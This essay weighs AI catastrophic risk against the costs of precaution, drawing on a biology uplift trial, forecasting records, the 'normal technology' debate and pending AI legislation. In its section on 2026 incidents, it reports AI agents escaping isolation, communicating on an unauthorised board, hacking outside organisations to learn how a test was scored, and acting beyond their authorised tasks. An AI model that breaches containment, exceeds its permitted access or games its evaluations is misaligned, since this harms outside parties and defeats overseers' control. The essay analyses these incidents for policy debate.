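Language models answer difficult questions about biology as well as many experts do, so people worry that the models could teach a novice to make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models help beginners do real laboratory work.

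In a study in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, were given five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic code. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have internet access and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Each person could spend up to 39 four-hour sessions on the tasks over eight weeks. They worked alone, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

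The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The models gave no visible advantage, but so few people succeeded that two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

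The team had expected many more people to succeed. After seeing how few did, they calculated that a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results hint at a modest benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and the AI group as a whole succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group completed each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that combined all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

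The participants' experience helps explain the small effect. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not always tell. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group lost faith in the models, while the group without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped.

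The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make novices competent virus-makers, but it is weak evidence about today's models, because most of it used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. Nobody has published a comparable trial of 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and they studied beginners, not trained scientists. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel biological or chemical weapons. This is a company's assessment of its own product, and it concerns well-resourced actors rather than the beginners in the trial.

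### Forecasts of progress that were too low

People who offer reassurance often say that powerful AI is a long way off. Forecasters who expected slow progress have a poor record of predicting how well AI would do on tests of its abilities.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected a best score of about 13% by mid-2022, but the actual score was 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute checked the short-term predictions from its 2022 tournament and found that participants had also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6%.

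The institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. To qualify, an AI would have to outperform the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, another 2026 report from the institute, says recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

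However, forecasters for the biology trial made the opposite mistake. Experts and superforecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on competition mathematics by mid-2022 | About 13% | 50% |
| AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | It did, in July 2025 |
| Novices who complete the central laboratory tasks with AI | 27% | 5.2% |
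| Novices who complete them without AI | 12% | 6.6% |

The forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Four cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that a person can be wrong about the speed of progress and still be right to doubt a particular harm. Low estimates of extinction risk do not always depend on expecting slow progress, since the sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues also expected very capable AI by 2100.

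### AI agents in other organisations' systems

Until recently, much of the evidence that AI systems might evade control came from experiments designed to provoke such behavior. People sometimes retold these experiments carelessly. In a 2024 experiment, researchers told Anthropic's model Claude that it would be retrained to behave badly. A popular social media account later reported that Claude had tried to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model). The account did not mention that the situation was staged, and one of the researchers objected.

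The incidents of 2026 affected real organisations. Between 11 and 13 July an attacker broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills.

After investigating, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

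On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. One of the models had made a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

Both companies then stopped some of their work. For two weeks, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. According to its post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks.

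OpenAI's September pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot without authorisation. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. According to Reuters, GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI shelved, had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

### Early confirmation or ordinary security failures

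People who fear a loss of control have a strong case that these incidents support them. They long warned that a capable system pursuing a goal might treat restrictions as obstacles, and that developers might not notice in time. In July hundreds of agents went beyond their test to learn how it was scored, and OpenAI took about a week to identify them as the likely attackers. The agents also communicated despite OpenAI's attempt to isolate them, which counts against the reassurance, common for years, that developers could simply keep a dangerous AI isolated.

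One comparison also suggests the problem can grow with capability. The Next Web reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack nobody had requested on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

The other side can point out that the July agents were taking a hacking test, so it is not very surprising that they hacked. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, and people have left computer systems badly secured for decades. The known damage was limited, the companies worked out what had happened, and they could stop the training. An agent that breaks rules to get a better score is also very different from one that tries to take control of the world. On this view, engineers need better barriers, monitoring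 and incident reporting, as they do for other dangerous software.

If AI were on course to escape human control, failures like these would probably come first, but a powerful, badly secured technology that people eventually learn to manage would probably produce some of them too. The evidence therefore favours the warning, but probably not by much. It would do so more strongly if agents kept getting past stronger barriers, or hid from investigators and resisted being shut down. If such incidents became rarer as the systems became more capable, that would favour the sceptics.

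The pauses are evidence against the warning that competition would prevent any company from stopping. But the summer pauses lasted weeks, not the six months requested in the 2023 letter, and each company decided for itself what to stop.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that anyone can put a useful probability on extinction from AI, offer the most developed alternative to the idea of a coming superintelligence. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a "normal technology", meaning a tool that people can stay in control of without drastic measures and that will change society over decades. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

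"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between the invention of new methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through society. New methods may arrive very quickly, but the later steps are slow. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until they rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers. Developers of self-driving cars needed two decades because they could not safely let a car learn by crashing. Where mistakes could cause serious harm, laws and caution slow adoption further. A widely used hospital program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

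Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that test scores show how useful a model is. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% on the American bar exam, but lawyers do many things that no exam measures. The biology trial supports them, since models that did well on written questions gave beginners little measurable help. Their figures on AI use are now old. The survey they cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

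In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor policies that help society withstand and recover from many kinds of failure, which they call resilience. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They admit that they cannot be certain and describe their account as the median outcome, without giving probabilities. A person could therefore accept their view of the most likely future and still worry about a less likely one.

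They have since made clear that their view depends on what gets built. In November 2025 they published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built strong AGI, able to do nearly all mental work as well as people, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and spread in the near future. They also agreed that nobody has solved the problem of giving AI systems the right aims, and that AI should not control critical systems. They still disagreed about how soon strong AGI might come.

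Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the original essay that the risks of AI come mainly from deployment, when people put it to use, rather than from development, so slow adoption would give society time to adapt. Events in 2026 challenged that argument, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested inside OpenAI, the company that made them. One could answer that OpenAI had in effect deployed the agents by letting them reach outside systems, and that the remedy is ordinary security. Even so, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms did not protect Hugging Face.

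## Choosing precautions when either error is possible

People who agree about how likely a danger is can still disagree about what to do, because the two possible mistakes have different consequences. They could waste resources on a precaution that nobody needed, or ignore a real danger and suffer the harm. Most homeowners insure against fire even though their houses will probably never burn down, but few would pay half the value of the house every year for the insurance.

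### When a precaution pays

Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, and *L* the loss if it is real and nobody acts. A measure removes a fraction *r* of that loss and costs *C*, which people pay whether or not the danger was real. On average the measure saves *p* × *r* × *L*, so it is worth its cost when

*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

Take a loss of 1,000 invented units and a measure that removes half of it. If the measure costs 1, it pays when the probability is above 0.2%. If it costs 100, it pays only above 20%. The forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's two studies fall on different sides of these lines:

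| Estimated risk from AI by 2100 | Measure costing 1 | Measure costing 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (median sceptic, 2023 study) | Does not pay | Does not pay |
| 0.38% (median superforecaster, 2022 tournament) | Pays | Does not pay |
| 3% (median AI expert, 2022 tournament) | Pays | Does not pay |
| 20% (median worried participant, 2023 study) | Pays | Breaks even |

The two studies covered slightly different disasters and the units are made up, so the table only illustrates the logic. If testing and reporting rules impose a small burden and a halt to AI development imposes a very large one, someone who infers a risk of a few percent from history can consistently support the rules and oppose the halt.

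The table overstates the benefit of the cheap measure, a reporting rule, because reporting reveals problems without fixing them. If the rule removes only 1% of the loss, its threshold rises from 0.2% to 10%. The benefits of different measures also overlap. If a cheap measure has already halved the loss, a halt that removes half of the rest saves 250 units instead of 500, so its threshold doubles to 40%.

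Someone who believes the risk is higher can dispute every number. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. At those odds, even the expensive measure is easily worth taking. Someone with this view can also argue that tests achieve little if nobody knows how to fix the problems they find, and that human extinction is far worse than a loss of 1,000 units. If the loss is 10,000 units, the expensive measure is worth taking at any risk above 2%.

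Opponents can also dispute the numbers. If one country halts and others carry on, the halt might prevent only 5% of the loss. It would then save at most 50 units while sacrificing 100, so it would do more harm than good even if the danger were certain.

### Thierer's case against precaution

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that people who call for precautions underestimate *C*. He defends "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try new technologies without asking for approval first. In an article on technology panics, Thierer (2013) ranks the possible responses to a risky technology from most to least restrictive:

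- Prohibition: the government bans the technology until its makers prove it safe.
- Anticipatory regulation: the government limits its use in advance, for example through licences.
- Resilience: schools, companies and governments prepare people for the risks with education, labels and tools.
- Adaptation: people learn to live with the risks by trial and error.

He notes that societies have adapted to hammers, although people sometimes kill with them. He would start with the two less restrictive responses and require evidence of clear harm or market failure before moving to the others.

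One of Thierer's objections to the precautionary principle is that it requires proof nobody can supply. An inventor can never rule out every harm that a critic might describe. The principle also doesn't account for the dangers that a new technology would have reduced. Thierer takes the phrase "trial without error" from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who pointed out that if people must know how something will turn out before they try it, they can't try anything, and so they keep the hazards they already have.

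Gmail is one of Thierer's examples. When Google announced the service in 2004, privacy groups objected that its software would scan messages to choose advertisements, and some wanted to ban the practice. Users got used to it, and those who disliked it could use another email service. By mid-2012 about 425 million people were using Gmail. Thierer writes that if politicians had acted on the fears, Gmail might never have reached the public.

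He thinks panics do damage even when no law follows, because people stop believing warnings and neglect larger risks. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) apply this argument to AI in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*. They grant that AI can pose real threats, but argue that extreme language leads to extreme rules. They cite the magazine editor Michael Cuenco, who called for an indefinite ban on AI, backed by industry codes that politicians would find hard to loosen.

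Thierer's argument works well for products like Gmail, where each failure is small and people can stop using them. But it depends on people surviving the errors. He accepts this when he says that a ban on private ownership of uranium may be right, because the possible loss is catastrophic. His dispute with people who fear extinction is therefore largely about whether advanced AI could also cause a catastrophic loss.

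R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* sums up his rule as letting experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat. The requirement that the threat be near-term is hard to defend when a poison acts slowly. It would have given regulators in 1925 little reason to act on leaded petrol.

### Nuclear power and the fuels that replaced it

Caution about nuclear power may have done more harm than any other case of caution on record. In 2007 Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in The Lancet that coal power in Europe killed about 25 people, mostly through air pollution, for each terawatt-hour of electricity, which is roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year. Their estimate for nuclear power was below 0.1 deaths per terawatt-hour.

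Several researchers have tried to count the deaths that followed when countries burned other fuels instead of using nuclear power. In a 2017 paper in the journal Energies, Peter Lang concluded that additional nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths by 2015 if reactor construction had kept accelerating as it did until the mid-1970s. That assumption is generous, since fear and regulation explain only part of the slowdown. American utilities were already cancelling orders before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive.

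Studies of single decisions are more reliable. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its reactors. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the replacement power, mainly from coal, killed about 1,100 people a year through air pollution. Japan shut down its reactors, and electricity prices rose. Matthew Neidell and his colleagues calculated that people then heated their homes less and at least 1,280 more died between 2011 and 2014, whereas the Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident.

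Nobody could name the people who died of coal smoke or cold because a reactor closed, so their deaths had little influence on the debate. Delaying AI could have victims of the same kind, such as patients who would have lived if a medicine had arrived sooner. An estimate of *C* has to include them, although nobody yet knows how many there would be.

The nuclear case is an imperfect precedent for AI. Reactors are safe partly because regulators were strict. Western regulators required a full containment building, which the Chernobyl reactor lacked. There is also a limit to how much damage a reactor accident can do, but people disagree about whether the same is true of an AI accident.

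Critics of precaution also cite Peru. According to the Hoover Institution, activists warned in the late 1980s that by-products of chlorine in drinking water might cause cancer, and Peruvian officials used this to justify ending chlorination in much of the country. A cholera epidemic that began in 1991 killed about 3,000 Peruvians in its first year. But the institution also reports that the officials faced a budget crisis, so the cancer scare may have been more an excuse for ending chlorination than the cause of that decision.

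### Laws made in fear

Governments also tend to choose precautions badly when they are frightened. An essay in New Humanist, a British magazine, warns that "panics fade, but laws linger", and that experts who expect extinction may come to see public debate, judicial review and expiry clauses as luxuries. It cites a 2024 report that proposed worldwide monitoring of the computing power used to train advanced AI. The report warned that this monitoring could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes.

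American nuclear secrecy shows how this can happen. After the Second World War, Congress made categories of nuclear information secret by default, according to Issues in Science and Technology. The law also kept private companies out of nuclear power until 1954. Officials used the secrecy against scientists who favoured civilian control, and withheld the evidence against those scientists from their lawyers. The secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union from building its bomb with help from spies.

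An earlier attempt at secrecy had backfired too. After American physicists began withholding papers on fission, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov noticed their absence and took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible. Some nuclear secrets did need protecting, but an estimate of what a precaution will achieve should include how rivals will respond to it.

### Losses that nobody can undo

Defenders of precaution argue that waiting can be worth more than a simple average of gains and losses implies. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when a step is irreversible and people expect to learn more.

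Imagine a technology that brings a gain of 100 if it is safe, and has a 5% chance of being ruinous instead. Waiting a year reduces the gain to 90. The average results are:

| Choice | Ruin is permanent (−1,000) | People can quickly reverse the harm (−50) |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 45 | 92.5 |
| Wait a year and learn whether it is safe | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 35.5 | 83 |

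If the harm is reversible, going ahead is best, as Thierer would expect. If it is permanent, going ahead still has a positive average result, but waiting nearly doubles it. Waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime, so a pause without research into the danger is worse than no pause.

Defenders also fear acting too late. Yoshua Bengio told New Humanist that people had decades to respond to climate change but might not have as long with AI. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock argue that a government needs years to hire specialists, set up secure ways to receive information and learn how to test AI systems. If it starts only once the danger is obvious, it may not have time to respond in proportion.

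Liability can replace advance rules for many harms from AI, but not for the largest. For ordinary accidents, a government can let companies experiment and make them pay for the damage, which gives them a reason to be careful. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, has drafted a bill that would hold AI developers liable in this way. But a company cannot pay more than it is worth, so once the damage exceeds that amount, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. After an extinction, there would be no court and nobody to compensate.

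### Very small probabilities of enormous losses

If *L* is large enough, the formula seems to justify almost anything. In a 2013 paper, Nick Bostrom used a conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ people (ten million billion) could live in the future if humanity survives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸). By that arithmetic, a government could justify sacrificing millions of living people for a reduction in risk too small to detect.

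Eliezer Yudkowsky described an extreme case in 2007 that he called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if the demand is refused. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can always name a number large enough to outweigh the doubt.

One reply is that an action with a tiny chance of preventing a disaster may also have a tiny chance of causing one. Paying the stranger might do so. Halting AI might lower one risk of extinction by a millionth but raise the risk of nuclear war by more. When the chances are this small, no evidence can show which effect is larger.

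Another approach is to ignore any chance below some cutoff. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. But small risks add up. If 20,000 laboratories each ran a 1-in-20,000 risk of the same disaster, each risk would fall below Buffon's cutoff, but the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%.

A third reply sets a limit on how bad any loss can be. Anyone who accepts such a limit must say that, beyond some point, further deaths do not make a loss worse.

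The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every way of weighing small chances of enormous benefits has an uncomfortable consequence. Suppose someone with a guaranteed benefit is offered a 99% chance of one ten times as large. Each later trade again makes the benefit ten times larger and reduces the chance to 99% of what it was. Each trade looks good, but after 1,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 23,000. One must accept that final gamble, refuse some trade that gives up very little for an enormous gain, or say that each trade is an improvement although the final gamble is worse than the original guarantee.

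Most people who fear AI do not need to settle this puzzle, because they do not think the probability is tiny. New Humanist cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 5% chance that superintelligence, if built, would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity within a century. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction, multiplied by 8 billion people, gives about 30 million expected deaths, without counting future generations.

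The puzzle can come back through *r*, because a particular measure may hardly change a danger that is fairly likely. Winter and Bullock write that if transformative AI may arrive soon, virtually anything a government does to improve the odds even marginally will be worth its cost. That goes too far, because proponents could claim a marginal benefit for many measures, and some would make matters worse. Anyone who proposes a measure should explain how it would reduce the risk and why the same money would not do more elsewhere.

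### What separated good precautions from bad ones

Four features help explain why some earlier precautions look better in hindsight than others: whether people could reverse them, whether anyone had to review them, who bore the burden, and whether those affected had agreed to them.

| Precaution | Reversible? | Review | Who bore the burden | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on recombinant DNA | Yes | Officials relaxed them as evidence came in | Researchers | Public hearings in several cities |
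| Limits on CFCs | Yes | Regular scientific assessments | Mainly manufacturers | Every country ratified the treaty |
| Nuclear secrecy | On paper | Officials decided case by case, in private | Scientists, companies and critics | Congress voted, but the public could not see what the law hid |
| Nuclear closures in Germany | Hardly, once crews dismantled the plants | Parliament could have changed course | People who breathed the smoke | Elected politicians, with wide public support |
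| Sterilisation in India | Rarely | None that protected the victims | Mostly poor people | Officials coerced many of them |

Reversibility matters most in a precaution because it limits the harm from a false alarm. Review dates make politicians reconsider whether a law is still needed. Without one, a law can stay in force only because nobody wants to be blamed for repealing it.

The burden matters because people are careless about harms that fall on others. Requiring their consent is a partial remedy, and it need not stop a technology from developing. Cambridge, Massachusetts, threatened to ban recombinant DNA research if its citizens' board could not agree on rules. After the city adopted rules, it became such a centre of the biotechnology industry that people nicknamed it Genetown, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

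These features come from a few cases chosen with hindsight, and they do not show whether a danger is real. The German closures had public consent and still caused deaths. The features can also weaken a good measure, since an expiry date lets an industry wait for a sound rule to lapse. They are most useful when the size of the danger is uncertain, as it is with AI.

### AI measures in late 2026

The US federal government relies mainly on companies' promises. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in June 2026 Donald Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for sharing advanced models with the government before release. The accord that six technology chiefs signed with him in September is also voluntary. It focuses on steps such as internal and external safety audits, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set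 their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). These measures impose little burden and are easy to undo, but a company can drop out just when checking it would matter most.

Some states have binding rules. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Such rules do well on all four features, because elected legislators passed them and can amend them, and they bind a few rich companies. The EU's AI Act goes further. New Humanist credits it with democratic consent and a focus on high-risk uses, but notes that it requires periodic reviews rather than setting an expiry date, which would force a real reconsideration.

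Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and several of their proposals would require reporting and audits. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes a plan by Senator Maria Cantwell for enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, also wants the government to have the power to investigate serious incidents.

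The case for reporting is stronger than the case for audits. Reporting is cheap and addresses a failure that has already happened. In July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were probably responsible. Audits cost more, and their value depends on whether auditors can recognise a dangerous model. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. This is a reason to start audits soon, but also to avoid treating a passed audit as proof of safety.

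Some people who expect very powerful AI would still go little further than this. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in 2025 that superintelligence might come soon, but that most proposals for governing it were premature. He prefers steps that people are unlikely to regret whatever happens. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while they build the ability to regulate later, through reporting rules, whistleblower protections and testing.

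A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has rules and reviews in place. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The EU uses the same threshold, but only to impose extra duties. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI passed it with GPT-4, released in 2023.

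R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), co-written by Thierer, objects that the pause has no fixed length and endangers a projected $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032. That figure measures spending, not benefits, so it overstates what a pause would destroy. The objection about length is sound, because the pause would end when the new department was ready, and a slow or hostile administration could extend it for years by doing nothing.

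The definition is another weakness. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar include any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor might argue that this covers products already on sale. The ban also has no expiry date, and Landes points out that only another act of Congress could undo it.

The bill does better on the other features than its critics acknowledge. Its direct burden would fall on powerful companies, and it would need the consent of Congress. Public consent is less clear. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but Landes notes that the local ballot measures were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on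 infrastructure.

The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats, and Trump can veto any that pass. If its sponsors revise it, they could give the pause a fixed end date that Congress would have to vote to extend, pay for research into controlling AI during the pause, and define the banned systems by dangerous abilities that an evaluator can test. Those changes would reduce the harm from an unnecessary halt, so a halt would be justified at a lower probability of danger.
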